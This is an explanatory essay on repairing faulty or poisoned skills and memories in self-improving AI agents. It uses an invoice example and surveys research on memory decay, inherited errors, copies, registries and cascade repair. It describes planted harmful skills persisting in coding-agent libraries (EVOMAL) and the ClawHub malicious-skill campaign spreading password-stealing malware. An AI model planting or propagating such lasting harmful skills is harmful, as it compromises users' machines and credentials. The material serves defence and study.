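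*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that write their own tools and keep them in a library for later tasks. The researchers planted harmful skills in the library at the start. They ran the agents through five rounds and withdrew the planted skills, then measured the share of tasks in which an agent added a newly written harmful skill. Three of the six models stayed affected after the removal, and Qwen3 still added harmful skills in 68% of tasks in the fifth round. Where the effect persisted, the agents' own copies of the planted skills had stayed in the library and served as examples for further skills. An administrator who checked only that the planted skills were gone would have missed these copies.

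Both studies used content designed to do harm and to last. The results show that a derived entry can remain after its source is gone, but not how often this would happen with an honest mistake such as the 5% edit.

### Ordinary mistakes with no attacker

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied what happens when an agent keeps its own past work as examples. One agent wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned routes for a self-driving car, and one classified network attacks. Most tests ran on GPT-4o-mini, now an old and small model. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the new output also closely resembled the stored output, which the paper calls experience-following. This helps if the stored output was right, but if it was wrong, the agent repeats the error and stores the result, making an error on the next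 similar task more likely.

The damage depended on what the agents were allowed to store. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent got right.

| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Every result | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Results that a model approved | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Results that matched the correct answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

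Two of the agents did clearly worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing. To isolate the effect of stored errors, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples with correct outputs in place of its own. The gap between the two versions grew over time when the agent stored everything or a model chose what to store, but shrank under the strict selection.

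These agents stored whole results, whereas the Halden note is a generalisation, so *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to it. The researchers took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. The model then wrote lessons from these puzzles, with the correct solution to each in front of it, and updated its memory after each one. After ten rounds it solved 10 of the 19 (52.6%). When it wrote the lessons from the whole set in one pass, it still solved all 19. (The abstract gives 54% as the share that failed, but the results in the body show that roughly this share was solved.) In a larger test with 33 puzzles and ten runs, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds.

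Nobody had given the model false information. Rewriting caused part of the trouble by removing the conditions under which a lesson held. For example, a procedure for putting an object somewhere began to look as if it also applied to tasks where the object had to be cleaned first. "Small differences from Halden are normal" has the same defect, since the five invoices don't show whether a 4% difference is normal on an order a hundred times larger.

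Old lessons also shaped new ones. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects by restricting how the model could update its memory. Accuracy was 43.2% with ordinary rewriting and 64.0% when the model could add and delete lessons but not edit existing ones. When it could only add lessons, accuracy was 50.0% if earlier lessons were visible during writing and 70.0% if they were hidden. Keeping only the raw records, with no lessons, gave 76.6%. The 20-point gain from hiding earlier lessons is the best evidence here that one faulty lesson can lead to another, even when the underlying facts are correct.

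This kind of decay is hard to roll back. The matching skill has a dated bad edit that somebody can revert, but a memory that loses one condition in each of ten rewrites may have no single version that anyone would call the faulty one.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou looked directly for inherited faults. They flagged a stored lesson if tasks that used it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. Lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves in most of the six settings, with a largest difference of 55 percentage points. They interpret this result cautiously, which is justified. Agents might use certain lessons more on hard tasks, which also fail more often, and the published totals don't include the group sizes. The association is consistent with faults passing from one lesson to the next but doesn't establish it.

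### Will later experience correct a bad lesson?

One could object that a tool for tracing lessons would be wasted effort, because the agent learned the Halden note from experience and further experience should correct it. If Halden's prices are wrong, the agent will presumably find out.

Bad examples can sometimes be weeded out by their results, provided that something reliable judges those results. Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that deletes a stored example once the agent has retrieved it often enough and the tasks it was used for have gone badly on average. With a strict evaluator, which compared results with the correct answers, the rule raised accuracy for all three agents, including the health-records agent, which rose from 38.89% to 42.65%. With a model as the evaluator, the health-records agent improved only slightly, from 31.35% to 32.04%, while the driving agent fell from 37.04%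 to 34.02% and the network agent from 60.67% to 53.08%. The invoice agent has no reliable evaluator. If it counts an invoice as a success when it clears without complaint, every use of the Halden note counts as a success, and the rule would not delete it.

The deeper difficulty is that a lesson can determine what evidence the agent collects. Say that Halden keeps billing above the order price, that the agent queries a share $a$ of these invoices, and that a query reveals an unjustified price with probability $c$. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one of the next $n$ invoices contradicts the note is

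$$1 - (1 - ac)^n.$$

If $c = 0.5$ and $n = 5$, an agent that queries every invoice has a 97% chance of finding out, while one that queries 2% of them has a 5% chance. Under the merged skill, the agent does not query Halden at all, so $a$ is zero and the agent has no chance of finding out, however many invoices it processes. Worse, each invoice that clears without a query gives the agent one more example of a normal difference.

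A wrong lesson is therefore usually harder to discover when it leads the agent to skip a check than when it leads the agent to check more. Had the agent concluded that Halden always overcharges, it would have queried every invoice, and within days it would have had replies to learn from. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in a shopping agent. One procedure in its memory led it to keep clicking through to the next page instead of buying. An agent stuck in that loop can't learn whether the purchase would have been right. When the researchers removed the procedure, the agent's success rate went up.

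Evidence from outside the agent's control can expose a wrong lesson even when the agent's own notes support it. An accountant who compares payments with orders at the end of the month will see Halden's prices whatever the notes contain. But the finding has to reach the agent, and somebody has to connect it with the right entry. Task results alone may give little sign of the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou ran 30 tasks with useful skills, with matching skills that contained a wrong rule, and with no skills. Success was 40% with the useful skills, 23% with none and 20% with the wrong ones. The agent with the wrong rules therefore completed about one fewer task in 30 than the agent without skills, a difference nobody would notice in daily work.

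Zhang and colleagues gave four recent models full freedom to inspect, revise and delete what they had stored. All four improved at first and then declined, so the freedom to correct their memory was not enough to keep it correct. GPT-5.5 started at 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and was at 68% after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 28% to 40% and then down to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48%. These are puzzle tasks, and a memory that mostly holds facts about suppliers may deteriorate less.

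Nor does deleting the bad lesson finish the matter, because the run records remain. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou use the name "error reproduction" for the cycle in which a faulty rule shapes actions and the records of those actions give rise to a new faulty rule. They split the risk for a single new lesson into three factors,

$$q \, \alpha \, \eta,$$

where $q$ is the probability that the lesson draws on records made under a faulty entry, $\alpha$ the probability that it then turns out faulty, and $\eta$ the probability that the agent stores it. With invented but plausible values of 0.25, 0.1 and 1, the product is 2.5%, or one new lesson in 40. The invoice agent wrote 40 entries in eleven days. Marking the 400 runs so that the agent draws no further lessons from them would bring $q$ to zero.

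An agent can also avoid storing lessons. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested a design that keeps the run records, works out fresh guidance for each task and discards it afterwards. Discarding the guidance beat storing it in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28 points. The agent loses the benefit of reliable lessons, and a faulty record can still mislead it, but it doesn't carry derived rules over to later tasks. At the opposite extreme, developers can train lessons into a model's weights, where no one can delete them the way they would delete a note.

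Halden can easily get the missing evidence by querying the next five invoices, regardless of the note. It can then use the replies to decide whether to keep the note.

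## Copies held by other agents and running sessions

The purchasing agent still has the file it copied on 5 March, which contains the 5% limit. A copy holds the text of some version of an entry, and rolling back the original doesn't change it. An unedited copy is easy to repair, unlike a derived entry such as the Halden note, because the company can replace it with the restored text without judging which parts are still true. An edited copy is harder to repair than an unedited one but easier than a derived entry. If the purchasing agent has added a rule about freight to its file, someone has to merge that rule into the restored text, as with the accountant's notes in the reconciliation file.

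### Where the copies are

The nearest copy of a rolled-back skill is usually in a session that is already running. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a skill, it adds the text to the conversation and doesn't reread the file on later turns. It watches the skill folders and picks up changes without a restart, but the changes apply only when the skill is next loaded. If the agent loads the skill again after a rollback, Claude Code adds the full restored text, because it differs from what is already in the context. The model then has both versions, and it isn't guaranteed to follow the restored one.

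When a long conversation fills the context, Claude Code replaces it with a summary and re-attaches the most recent load of each skill, up to 5,000 tokens (word fragments) per skill and 25,000 in total. A session that hasn't reopened the matching skill since the rollback can therefore still contain the 5% text after the summary. A session that has reopened it would contain the 0.5% text, although the summary may still mention 5%. It is safer to end every session that loaded the faulty version and start new ones, even if this means losing some unfinished work.

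A sub-agent, which an agent starts to handle part of a job, can receive a skill's text in two ways. Developers can have the full text loaded into the sub-agent's context at the start, or the main agent can write "pass differences up to 5%" into the task it hands over. In the second case, the sub-agent has the rule without a version number. Neither kind of sub-agent picks up a rollback while it is working, so the company has to stop them too.

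Other copies sit on disk, in another agent's library or as an installed package. A forgotten copy can override the repaired original. If an employee's personal folder and a shared project both contain a skill with the same name, Claude Code runs the personal one, so restoring the project's skill changes nothing for that employee. Text in an email or chat message is even harder to deal with, because no update reaches it and somebody may paste it into a new skill months later.

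Some agents share lessons with each other automatically. In *Forget to Improve*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe small devices that exchange lessons over an unreliable wireless link. They tested the design on two robot arms and a hub. Each device scores lessons by estimated value minus estimated harm, per byte, and uses the score to decide which to keep, send and accept from others. None of these decisions recalls a lesson already sent, so if the sender later drops it, the receiver keeps its copy until the copy's own score falls too low.

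The score may never fall for a fault like the 5% limit, because the system estimates how helpful an entry is from how consistently the agent answers with the entry in its context, without checking whether the answers are correct. A clear but wrong limit would produce very consistent answers.

### Each copy has its own aftermath

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* argues that replication increases the number of repairs needed, because every copy is another place where the fault can act, and correcting only the source leaves agents working from different rules. The survey therefore recommends keeping a record of where text has spread, so that a correction can follow the same paths. In the invoice case, the company also has to examine the purchasing agent's own runs, artifacts and notes since 5 March, even after it has replaced the file.

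Suppose that each of $n$ holders misses a correction with probability $m$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one faulty copy remains is

$$1 - (1-m)^n.$$

If 20 holders each have an independent 5% chance of missing a recall, there is a 64% chance that at least one will miss it. Real failures are rarely independent, since one broken update service can cut off many holders at once, but a complete recall still becomes less likely as copies spread.

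A copy can also do more damage than the original. The survey distinguishes between adding places where a text can take effect and moving it somewhere it has more authority. In its example, a planning agent tells another agent that a customer "may prefer email; verify before sending". If this arrives as "send email to the customer", a tentative observation has become an order. A copy can do more damage even if its wording is unchanged. If the purchasing agent can accept suppliers' revised prices, a 5% tolerance in its file commits the company to paying more, and a later check of the invoice would find nothing wrong.

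The survey relies mainly on reasoning and studies of attacks, and it describes the evidence on repairing what has already spread as sparse. The closest figures it reports come from MAPLE-Guard, a system that checks memories as they pass from one agent's private store into shared memory and on to other agents. With MAPLE-Guard, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 38.2% to 0.9% in one test and from 34.7% to 0.2% in another. The survey notes that these tests measured how well the system blocked the spread and did not test the repair of earlier copies.

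### How a correction arrives

If the company reverts the matching skill at 1 p.m. on 12 March, the effect on the purchasing agent's copy depends on how that copy is connected to the source.

| Arrangement | The purchasing agent's copy after 1 p.m. |
|---|---|
| It reads the source at every load | The next load has 0.5% |
| It checks for updates | It has 0.5% after the next successful check |
| The source sends a notice | It keeps 5% until a person or program acts on the notice |
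| It has fixed its version at 8, or has a plain copy with no link | It keeps 5% until someone happens to replace it |

The first arrangement keeps no second copy on disk. Claude Code, for example, accepts a skill folder that is only a pointer to a folder elsewhere on the machine. The drawback is that faults in the source reach the agent as quickly as corrections do, and the agent can't load the skill if the source is unavailable.

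Claude Code also offers the second arrangement, for skills stored in a user's online account. It checks for changes about every 10 minutes while the session is in use and about every 40 minutes while it is idle. The purchasing agent would have the restored file by about 1:10 if its session is in use, or by about 1:40 if it is idle. If the machine can't reach the account, Claude Code loads the files an earlier session downloaded, so a disconnected machine may keep the 5% while it is offline.

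A program that checks for updates by looking for a higher version number can miss a rollback. If version 8 is faulty and the store makes version 7 the default again, a program holding version 8 will find nothing newer and keep the faulty version. It will find the restored text if the store saves it as version 9. The program should instead check which version is current, whatever its number.

Sending a notice requires a list of everything that holds a copy. Unless the store logged the purchasing agent's 5 March download, nobody may know that the agent needs a notice.

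Pinning a version is often sensible, because it protects the holder from bad updates. If the purchasing agent had pinned version 7 in February, the edit of 1 March would not have reached it. It pinned version 8 instead, so pinning now keeps the fault in place.

### What a software registry does

Software registries have rules for withdrawing a faulty release. Rust programmers publish packages on the registry crates.io and download them with a program named Cargo. The Rust Project's manual page *cargo yank* describes the command for withdrawing a version. Yanking a version removes it from the index Cargo uses to select versions, but it deletes no data, and the registry's download link still works. Cargo won't select the yanked version for a new project, but a project with an existing lock file, which records the exact versions it uses, can keep using it.

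The manual gives the example of a crate with versions 1.5.0, 1.5.1 and 1.5.2. If the maintainers yank 1.5.0, a new project that accepts any compatible version gets one of the other two. A new project that requires exactly 1.5.0 gets an error. The manual therefore advises maintainers to publish a compatible fix before they yank anything. For a faulty skill, an error might be better than no error, since somebody would look into it. But the purchasing agent is like a project with a lock file, so it would carry on without getting an error.

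The Rust Project recommends yanking only in exceptional circumstances. It usually prefers to handle security flaws through RustSec, a service that informs users and encourages them to upgrade, because yanking can disrupt projects that the flaw doesn't affect. If a release contains a leaked password or key, the manual recommends revoking that credential immediately, because nobody can know who has already copied it.

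The same approach can work for a faulty skill. The company may not find every copy of the 5% rule, but it can limit what the copies do. If the purchasing system itself blocked any price more than 0.5% above the order, the number in the agent's file would matter much less.

### The skills removed from ClawHub

ClawHub, the official skill registry for the open-source personal AI assistant OpenClaw, faced this problem in early 2026. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), researchers found more than 230 harmful skills on ClawHub and the code-hosting site GitHub between 27 January and 1 February. Attackers disguised the skills as useful tools, such as automated cryptocurrency traders, and used the documentation to trick users into installing malware. Other counts are higher. eSecurity Planet's *Hundreds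 of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* attributes 335 skills to a single operation called ClawHavoc, while VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports 1,184.

ClawHub has since removed the skills from these early campaigns or marked them as malicious, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. ClawHub also began screening published skills with the malware-scanning service VirusTotal.

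Removing a skill's listing doesn't remove copies that users have already installed. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* describes skills as folders of executable code that, once installed, can interact directly with the user's files. Users seem to have had to do the cleanup themselves. ClawHub had taken down the malicious skills it identified, but Remote OpenClaw's *ClawHub Malicious Skills* warned that anyone who had installed skills between January and March might be compromised. VPNCentral told readers to audit everything they had installed, delete skills they didn't recognise and replace all their credentials.

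This advice suggests that ClawHub had not deleted the copies remotely. Neither outlet is a strong source, though, and it is unclear how many users followed the advice or how many copies are still in use. Deleting the folder would not have been enough for a user who had already run the malware.

An anonymous page on uinat.pages.dev describes Clawdex, a Koi Security tool that compares installed skills with a list of known malicious ones. If the description is right, the tool can check copies that a marketplace can't reach, but only on machines whose owners choose to run it.

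### Ways to recall a copy

| Means | What must be in place before the copying | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal list | The holder's harness keeps each entry's name and version and checks the list before loading | Copies that have lost their label, and holders that don't check |
| Content hash | Nothing in the copy itself, but the store must keep the faulty text and the company needs access to the holders' files | Edited or shortened copies |
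| Expiry date | Each copy carries a date, and the holder's harness refuses to load expired text | Holders that ignore the date, and text already in a running session |
| Confirmation from each holder | The store records everyone who takes a copy | Unregistered holders, including those who copied from a copy |

A content hash is a short code computed from a file's exact contents. Identical files have the same hash even if their names differ, but changing a single character produces a different hash. The company still has version 8, so on 12 March it can compute that file's hash and search for it in every library it can open. If the purchasing agent changed "invoice" to "quotation" in its copy, the search will miss that copy, even though it still contains the 5%. A text search for "5%" would find it, along with every note about a 5% discount. Text inside a running session may not match the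 hash either, because Claude Code can fill in names and folder paths before the model sees the text.

An expiry date can limit the use of copies even when nobody knows who holds them. If every copy is valid for $L$ days after the holder took or renewed it, no holder that respects the date will load the faulty text more than $L$ days after the rollback. With $L = 7$, the copy of 5 March expires on 12 March. But if the purchasing agent renewed it at 9 a.m. that day, four hours before the rollback, it could load the 5% limit until 19 March. A shorter period reduces this delay but makes the agent more dependent on the source being available. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* suggests that an expired entry should remain available for audits but have no authority over current actions.

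A recall can't be known to have worked until the holder of the copy confirms it, and a reply of "done" gives too little detail. The survey recommends a report on which stores and descendants the holder checked, what tests it ran, what it couldn't reach and whether any matches remained. The purchasing agent's owner could test for this by opening a new session with the ordering tools disconnected and submitting a price 4% above the order. If the agent accepts it, a copy or a derived note is still active somewhere. The owner must also pass the recall on to anyone who copied from the purchasing agent, because the original store has no record of those copies.

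Expiry and confirmation work well together because expiry covers unknown holders and confirmation covers those that can spend money. If the company had set up neither by 5 March, it can only search the files it can reach and ask around.

### Backups that bring the entry back

Backups usually stay unread until something fails. If the company backs up the agent's store every night, each backup from 1 to 11 March has version 8 as the current version. If a disk fails on 20 March and an administrator restores the 11 March backup, the agent goes back to 5%, eight days after the company repaired the skill. Altering old backups is risky and sometimes impossible, so it is better to keep a list of withdrawn versions and apply it after every restore, before the agent starts. The list has to be stored outside the backup, because a copy saved on 11 March can't include a withdrawal made on 12 March.

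Synchronisation can also bring back a deleted entry. If a user deletes the folder of a synchronised skill, Claude Code downloads it again at the next sync unless the user has also turned the skill off in the online account. Claude Code only downloads these skills, but in systems that copy changes in both directions, a laptop offline since 10 March could upload its old file as though it were new. Such systems commonly keep a deletion marker, called a tombstone, so that other machines can tell a deleted entry from one they have yet to receive.

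A withdrawal record or tombstone has to last at least as long as any copy that could return to use. If the company keeps backups for 90 days, the 11 March backup remains usable until 9 June, and an unused laptop may hold the old file for longer.

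## Tracing and repairing what depends on the reverted entry

A search for the exact text of version 8 finds copies of the matching skill but none of the six derived entries. To find those, the company has to follow recorded links from version 8. It can then disable everything it finds this way and work out which entries are worth rebuilding.

### Influence edges

When an agent uses one entry to produce another, a recorded link from the first to the second is called an influence edge. A cascade is a faulty entry plus every entry that can be reached from it by following these edges. Links based on similarity or time order are easier to obtain, but they give the wrong cascade.

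Suppose that on 6 March, after the faulty edit, the agent noted Halden's new postal address. The entry resembles the note on Halden's prices, but the address would be the same under any price limit. A skill for setting up new suppliers may share few words with the matching skill and still repeat its 5% figure. StateGraph, the system in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), therefore uses similarity only to suggest pairs of entries that might be linked. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record what agents do, stores time order only as timestamps, not as edges. Time can still rule out a link, because an entry last changed in February can't depend on an edit of 1 March.

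Influence also differs from support. The survey points out that a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. The company therefore needs influence edges to find the entries it should examine, and evidence of support to decide which to keep.

The reliability of an edge depends on where it came from. A log records only what was in the context, so a model or a person has to judge afterwards which parts affected the result. The survey treats the agent's own statement about its sources as the weakest kind of record, since a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions.

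*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) starts with the log and draws an edge from every entry that was in the context. It gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the source influenced the result, and ignores edges that don't exceed a threshold. The weights can come from a second model's scores or, where the operator has access to the model's internals, from its attention values. Ignoring weak edges avoids some needless repairs but can cut a long chain. In one scripted test, the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% at each step, so the fifth edge has a weight of 0.22. A threshold of 0.3 would keep the first four edges and lose everything beyond them. For a cleanup, it is usually safer to keep the weak edges and do some unnecessary checking than to risk leaving a faulty entry in use.

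### MemoRepair's procedure

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) sets out a full procedure for repairing a cascade. It applies when somebody deletes or corrects a source, or changes a tool so that old instructions no longer work. A rollback counts as a correction, with version 8 as the faulty source and the 0.5% text as its replacement.

The procedure begins by computing the cascade. Let $F$ be the set of faulty entries and $E$ the influence edges. Then

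$$C(F) = \text{Reach}(F; E), \qquad D(F) = C(F) \setminus F,$$

where $C(F)$ is the cascade, including the faulty entries themselves, and $D(F)$ holds the derived entries.

MemoRepair quarantines all of $C(F)$ before it repairs anything, so the agent can no longer retrieve any of it. *PACMI* (2026), a related design, likewise keeps the original text of an invalidated memory on file so that people can trace what happened. Withdrawing everything first means the agent also has to work without the sound entries in the cascade. When Zhao and colleagues skipped this step, the repair took 52% as long, but the agent could still use every affected entry while it ran.

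The system then tries to rebuild each derived entry from retained evidence, meaning everything outside the cascade plus the replacement text. If a program produced the entry, the system can rerun it. If the entry is a summary or a skill, a model can rewrite it if enough evidence remains. Otherwise, the system removes the entry without replacing it.

Each possible repair $i$ has a value $w_i$, a cost $c_i$ and a set $P_i$ of other withdrawn entries that the system must repair first. The number $v_i$ is 1 if the repair can run and 0 if it can't, for example because it needs an entry that nobody can rebuild. MemoRepair chooses which repairs to carry out by solving

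$$\max_x \sum_i (w_i - \lambda c_i)\,x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i \le v_i, \quad x_i \le x_j \ \text{ for all } j \in P_i, \quad x_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if repair $i$ is selected and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily cost counts against value. The condition $x_i \le x_j$ means the system can't select an entry without also selecting everything it needs.

Finally, the system carries out the selected repairs, starting with those that other repairs depend on. It validates each repaired entry and republishes the ones that pass. If a repair fails, that entry and everything that depends on it stay withdrawn.

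### The six derived entries

Suppose the harness has logged complete influence edges since 1 March. Invoices, orders and contracts don't depend on version 8, so they count as retained evidence. The run records do depend on it, so the company leaves them out when rebuilding.

The six entries are a weekly summary, a supplier-onboarding skill that the agent built from that summary, a cached table of the highest acceptable price for each open order, and three notes about the supplier Halden. The agent has merged the third note into its supplier-query skill. In this version of the example, Halden also has a signed contract that lets it add up to 4% for freight, and the agent had that contract in its context when it wrote the second note. The values and costs are invented, and both are in euros, so $\lambda$ is 1.

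| Derived entry | Written with the help of | Possible repair | Needs first | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly summary | Version 8 | Match the week's invoices again at 0.5% and rewrite it | Nothing | 10 − 25 = −15 |
| Onboarding skill | Weekly summary | Rewrite it from the new summary | Weekly summary | 60 − 20 = 40 |
| Cached table | Version 8 | Run the program again | Nothing | 30 − 5 = 25 |
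| Note on Halden's five invoices | Version 8 | Rewrite it from the invoices, without "approved" | Nothing | 5 − 10 = −5 |
| Note that Halden's differences are normal | Previous note and the contract | Rewrite it from the contract | Nothing | 40 − 10 = 30 |
| Advice not to query Halden, in the supplier-query skill | Previous note | Restore the skill from before the merge | Nothing | 20 − 2 = 18 |

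Repairing the weekly summary would cost €25, which is more than the summary alone is worth. But the company can't restore the onboarding skill without it, and repairing both gains €25, so the company does. It also repairs the table, the contract-based note and the supplier-query skill, for a total gain of €98. It leaves the note on the five invoices withdrawn because rebuilding it would cost more than the note is worth.

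With six entries, anyone can check the combinations by hand. For larger cascades, Zhao and colleagues turn the selection into a minimum-cut problem, which works like a network of water pipes between a tap and a drain. Each entry worth repairing has a pipe from the tap, as wide as the entry's net value. Each entry with a negative net value has a pipe to the drain, as wide as the loss. A pipe too wide to cut runs from each entry to every entry it needs. The aim is to stop water from reaching the drain by cutting the smallest total width of pipe.

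Cutting a pipe from the tap means giving up a worthwhile repair. If the company instead cuts a pipe to the drain, it makes a repair at a loss because another repair depends on it. In the example, water can reach the drain only through the onboarding skill and then the weekly summary, so the company can cut either the skill's pipe from the tap, with a width of 40, or the summary's pipe to the drain, with a width of 15. It cuts the narrower one and repairs both entries. The best set of entries to repair is everything that still gets water from the tap after the cut, and standard algorithms find it without trying every combination.

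The supplier-query skill shows a drawback of recording edges between whole entries. Only one sentence in it came from the Halden note, but the withdrawal takes the whole skill out of service until the company restores the earlier version. That version lacks any good edits made since the merge.

Rebuilding is also less predictable here than in the tools that inspired it, which programmers have long used to rebuild only the files affected by a change. *MemShift* (2026), a paper on updating derived memories, observes that these tools benefit from deterministic rebuilds. Rebuilding the cached table is deterministic too, so the maximum for a €1,000 order will return from €1,050 to €1,005 every time. But a model that rewrites the weekly summary may make a new mistake, so the company has to check the result.

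A rebuilt onboarding skill can be well formed and still contain the 5% figure, so checking its format isn't enough. Zhao and colleagues found a false-pass rate of 88.6% with format checks alone, 29.8% with task tests alone, and zero with their full set of checks. They warn that an entry that passes can still be wrong in some future situation. The company could try the rebuilt skill on a test invoice 3% above the order and keep the skill withdrawn if the agent approves the invoice.

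### How much comes back

Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair and six existing memory systems on records from ToolBench, a collection of tasks in which agents call software tools, and MemoryArena, a benchmark with memories spread over many sessions. After a source changed, the existing systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the cascade usable, and at least 92.4% of later actions used invalid information. None of the six was designed to withdraw a cascade, so these figures show what happens without that function but are weak evidence of how well the systems perform the tasks they were designed for.

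MemoRepair left none of the cascade usable because it blocks every entry that the edges reach, and the researchers had given it complete edges. Blocking everything without repairing anything would also score zero. The number of entries restored is more informative, and the table gives it as a percentage of those that could be repaired.

| What happened to the source | ToolBench, MemoRepair | ToolBench, every repair attempted | MemoryArena, MemoRepair | MemoryArena, every repair attempted |
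|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 22.4 | 24.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Corrected | 45.1 | 48.8 | 33.1 | 35.6 |
| Tool changed | 36.5 | 38.7 | 17.0 | 18.4 |

More than half of the repairable entries stayed withdrawn in every case, mostly because repairs couldn't run or failed validation. The selection formula accounted for little of the loss, since attempting every repair that could run restored only slightly more entries. By skipping repairs that weren't worth the effort, MemoRepair saved 24% to 43% of the repair work. Deletion did worst on MemoryArena because many records and answers there need the deleted parent as an input. A rollback is closer to a correction, since it supplies a replacement parent, but the company should still expect to lose a good part of what the agent learned in those eleven days. The invented example restores five of six entries, which is a larger share than these results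 suggest is likely.

The effect of the repairs on an agent's work is harder to judge. Zhao and colleagues report that a correction in ToolBench lowers their task score by 1.11 points with MemoRepair, 1.96 if the system withdraws the cascade without repairing it, and 2.78 if it does nothing. However, they compute the score from which of a task's entries are missing or out of date, not from whether an agent completed the task. The score also drops twice for a faulty entry left in use, once because the entry has no repaired successor and once because its old text is still visible. Part of the reported benefit therefore comes from how they defined the score.

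The procedure also worked when the machines sharing a store lost contact and later rejoined. No affected entry was usable afterwards, and the repair took 12% longer. The test covers replicas within the same system, but not the purchasing agent's separate copy, which the company's influence edges don't reach unless somebody recorded the copying.

### Lessons trained into the weights

An influence edge can also lead to an adapter, whose weights don't change when the stored text does. Zhao and colleagues tested this on an adapter trained on ToolBench data, scoring how far the model suppressed what it should forget. The score rose only from 8.7% before any repair to 12.5% after MemoRepair had cleaned the store, so the trained-in material was almost intact.

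Changing only the weights with LUNE, an unlearning method that adjusts a model to suppress chosen material, raised the score to 85.7%. However, 83.4% of later actions still used stale information because the faulty text remained in the store. Repairing both the weights and the store gave a score of 86.4%, and no action used stale information. Retraining the adapter from the retained data gave a score of 91.8% but took 8.4 times as much computation as LUNE.

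If the company has trained an adapter on the agent's March runs, restoring the matching skill and cleaning all six entries would still leave the 5% habit in the model. The simplest remedy is to switch back to an adapter from before 1 March, if one exists.

### When an edge is missing

MemoRepair's result of zero depends on having every edge. When Zhao and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the edges before the repair, 17.7% of the cascade remained usable.

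The loss is so large because a missing edge hides everything beyond it. If the harness failed to log that the agent used version 8 when it wrote the weekly summary, a trace from version 8 finds neither the summary nor the onboarding skill, even though the edge between those two is intact. For an entry at the end of a single chain of $L$ edges, where each edge is missing independently with probability $p$, the chance of overlooking it is

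$$1 - (1-p)^L.$$

This calculation fits Zhao and colleagues' measurements well, though they don't make it themselves. Since $1 - 0.99^{19.4} \approx 0.177$, a chain of about 19 edges would behave as their cascades did with 1% of edges missing. The same length comes close to their other results. The last column of the table comes from this calculation, not from the paper's data.

| Edges missing | Cascade still usable, measured | Calculated for a chain of 19.4 edges |
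|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 32.4% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 63.0% |

The fit doesn't prove the chains were that long. The paper gives no chain lengths, and it describes some cascades as having only a few dependents, so some other structure may produce the same curve. The invoice agent's longest chain has three edges, from version 8 through two Halden notes to the supplier-query skill. If 1% of edges were missing, the chance of overlooking that skill would be about 3%.

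A second test, *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found a much milder effect. The agent in this test publishes software packages and other items only if they pass verification. A package may pass because its signing key is valid, and if somebody later revokes the key, the stored verdict is out of date. The agent's memory may contain both the verdict and the revocation with nothing connecting them. When its memory stored facts separately, the agent published 62% of the items whose problem lay further up the chain of dependencies.

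The researchers' system, Tether, records the exact versions each verdict rests on. Whenever the agent reads its memory, Tether follows these links through the whole store and shows any verdict with a failed source as unsettled, so the agent checks again. With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of the failing items. When the researchers removed 5%, 10% and 20% of the links, the agent published 5.8%, 10.5% and 21.2% of the failing items, close to the percentage of links missing in each case.

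The two tests measured different outcomes. Zhao and colleagues counted entries that remained usable, while Wang and colleagues counted bad publications, which an agent with an outdated verdict may still avoid by checking. In a variant where the agent received some relations in a different session from the verdicts, it published 40 of the 81 failing items whose chain was missing an edge, but only 1 of the 370 whose chain was complete. How far the effects of a gap in the record spread therefore depends on the chains and on what the agent does with the faulty text. In both tests, though, most of the damage came through missing edges.

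In the same variant, Tether recorded every edge when users stated an item's dependencies in the session that verified the item. When users stated them in a later session, Tether recorded only 65.8% of the edges, and the agent published 22.1% of the failing items.

Reconstructing dependencies afterwards is much less reliable than recording them while the agent writes. StateGraph tries to recover them from past conversations. For each possible pair of entries, a model judges whether the dependent entry would still hold if its premise were no longer valid. In the invoice case, the onboarding skill would not hold without the weekly summary. The Halden note would still hold without the five approvals because the contract also supports it. Halden's address would not be affected.

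The test reduced the share of entries that StateGraph wrongly invalidated, among those that should have stayed, from 19.0% to 5.2%. But the search for candidate pairs found only 62.5% of the true dependencies, and the later steps could not recover the rest. The final set of edges had an F1 score of 61.7%, a measure that combines the share of true edges found and the share of proposed edges that are correct. Wang and colleagues wrote the 50 cases themselves, and the same model both proposed and judged the edges, so it could repeat its own mistakes.

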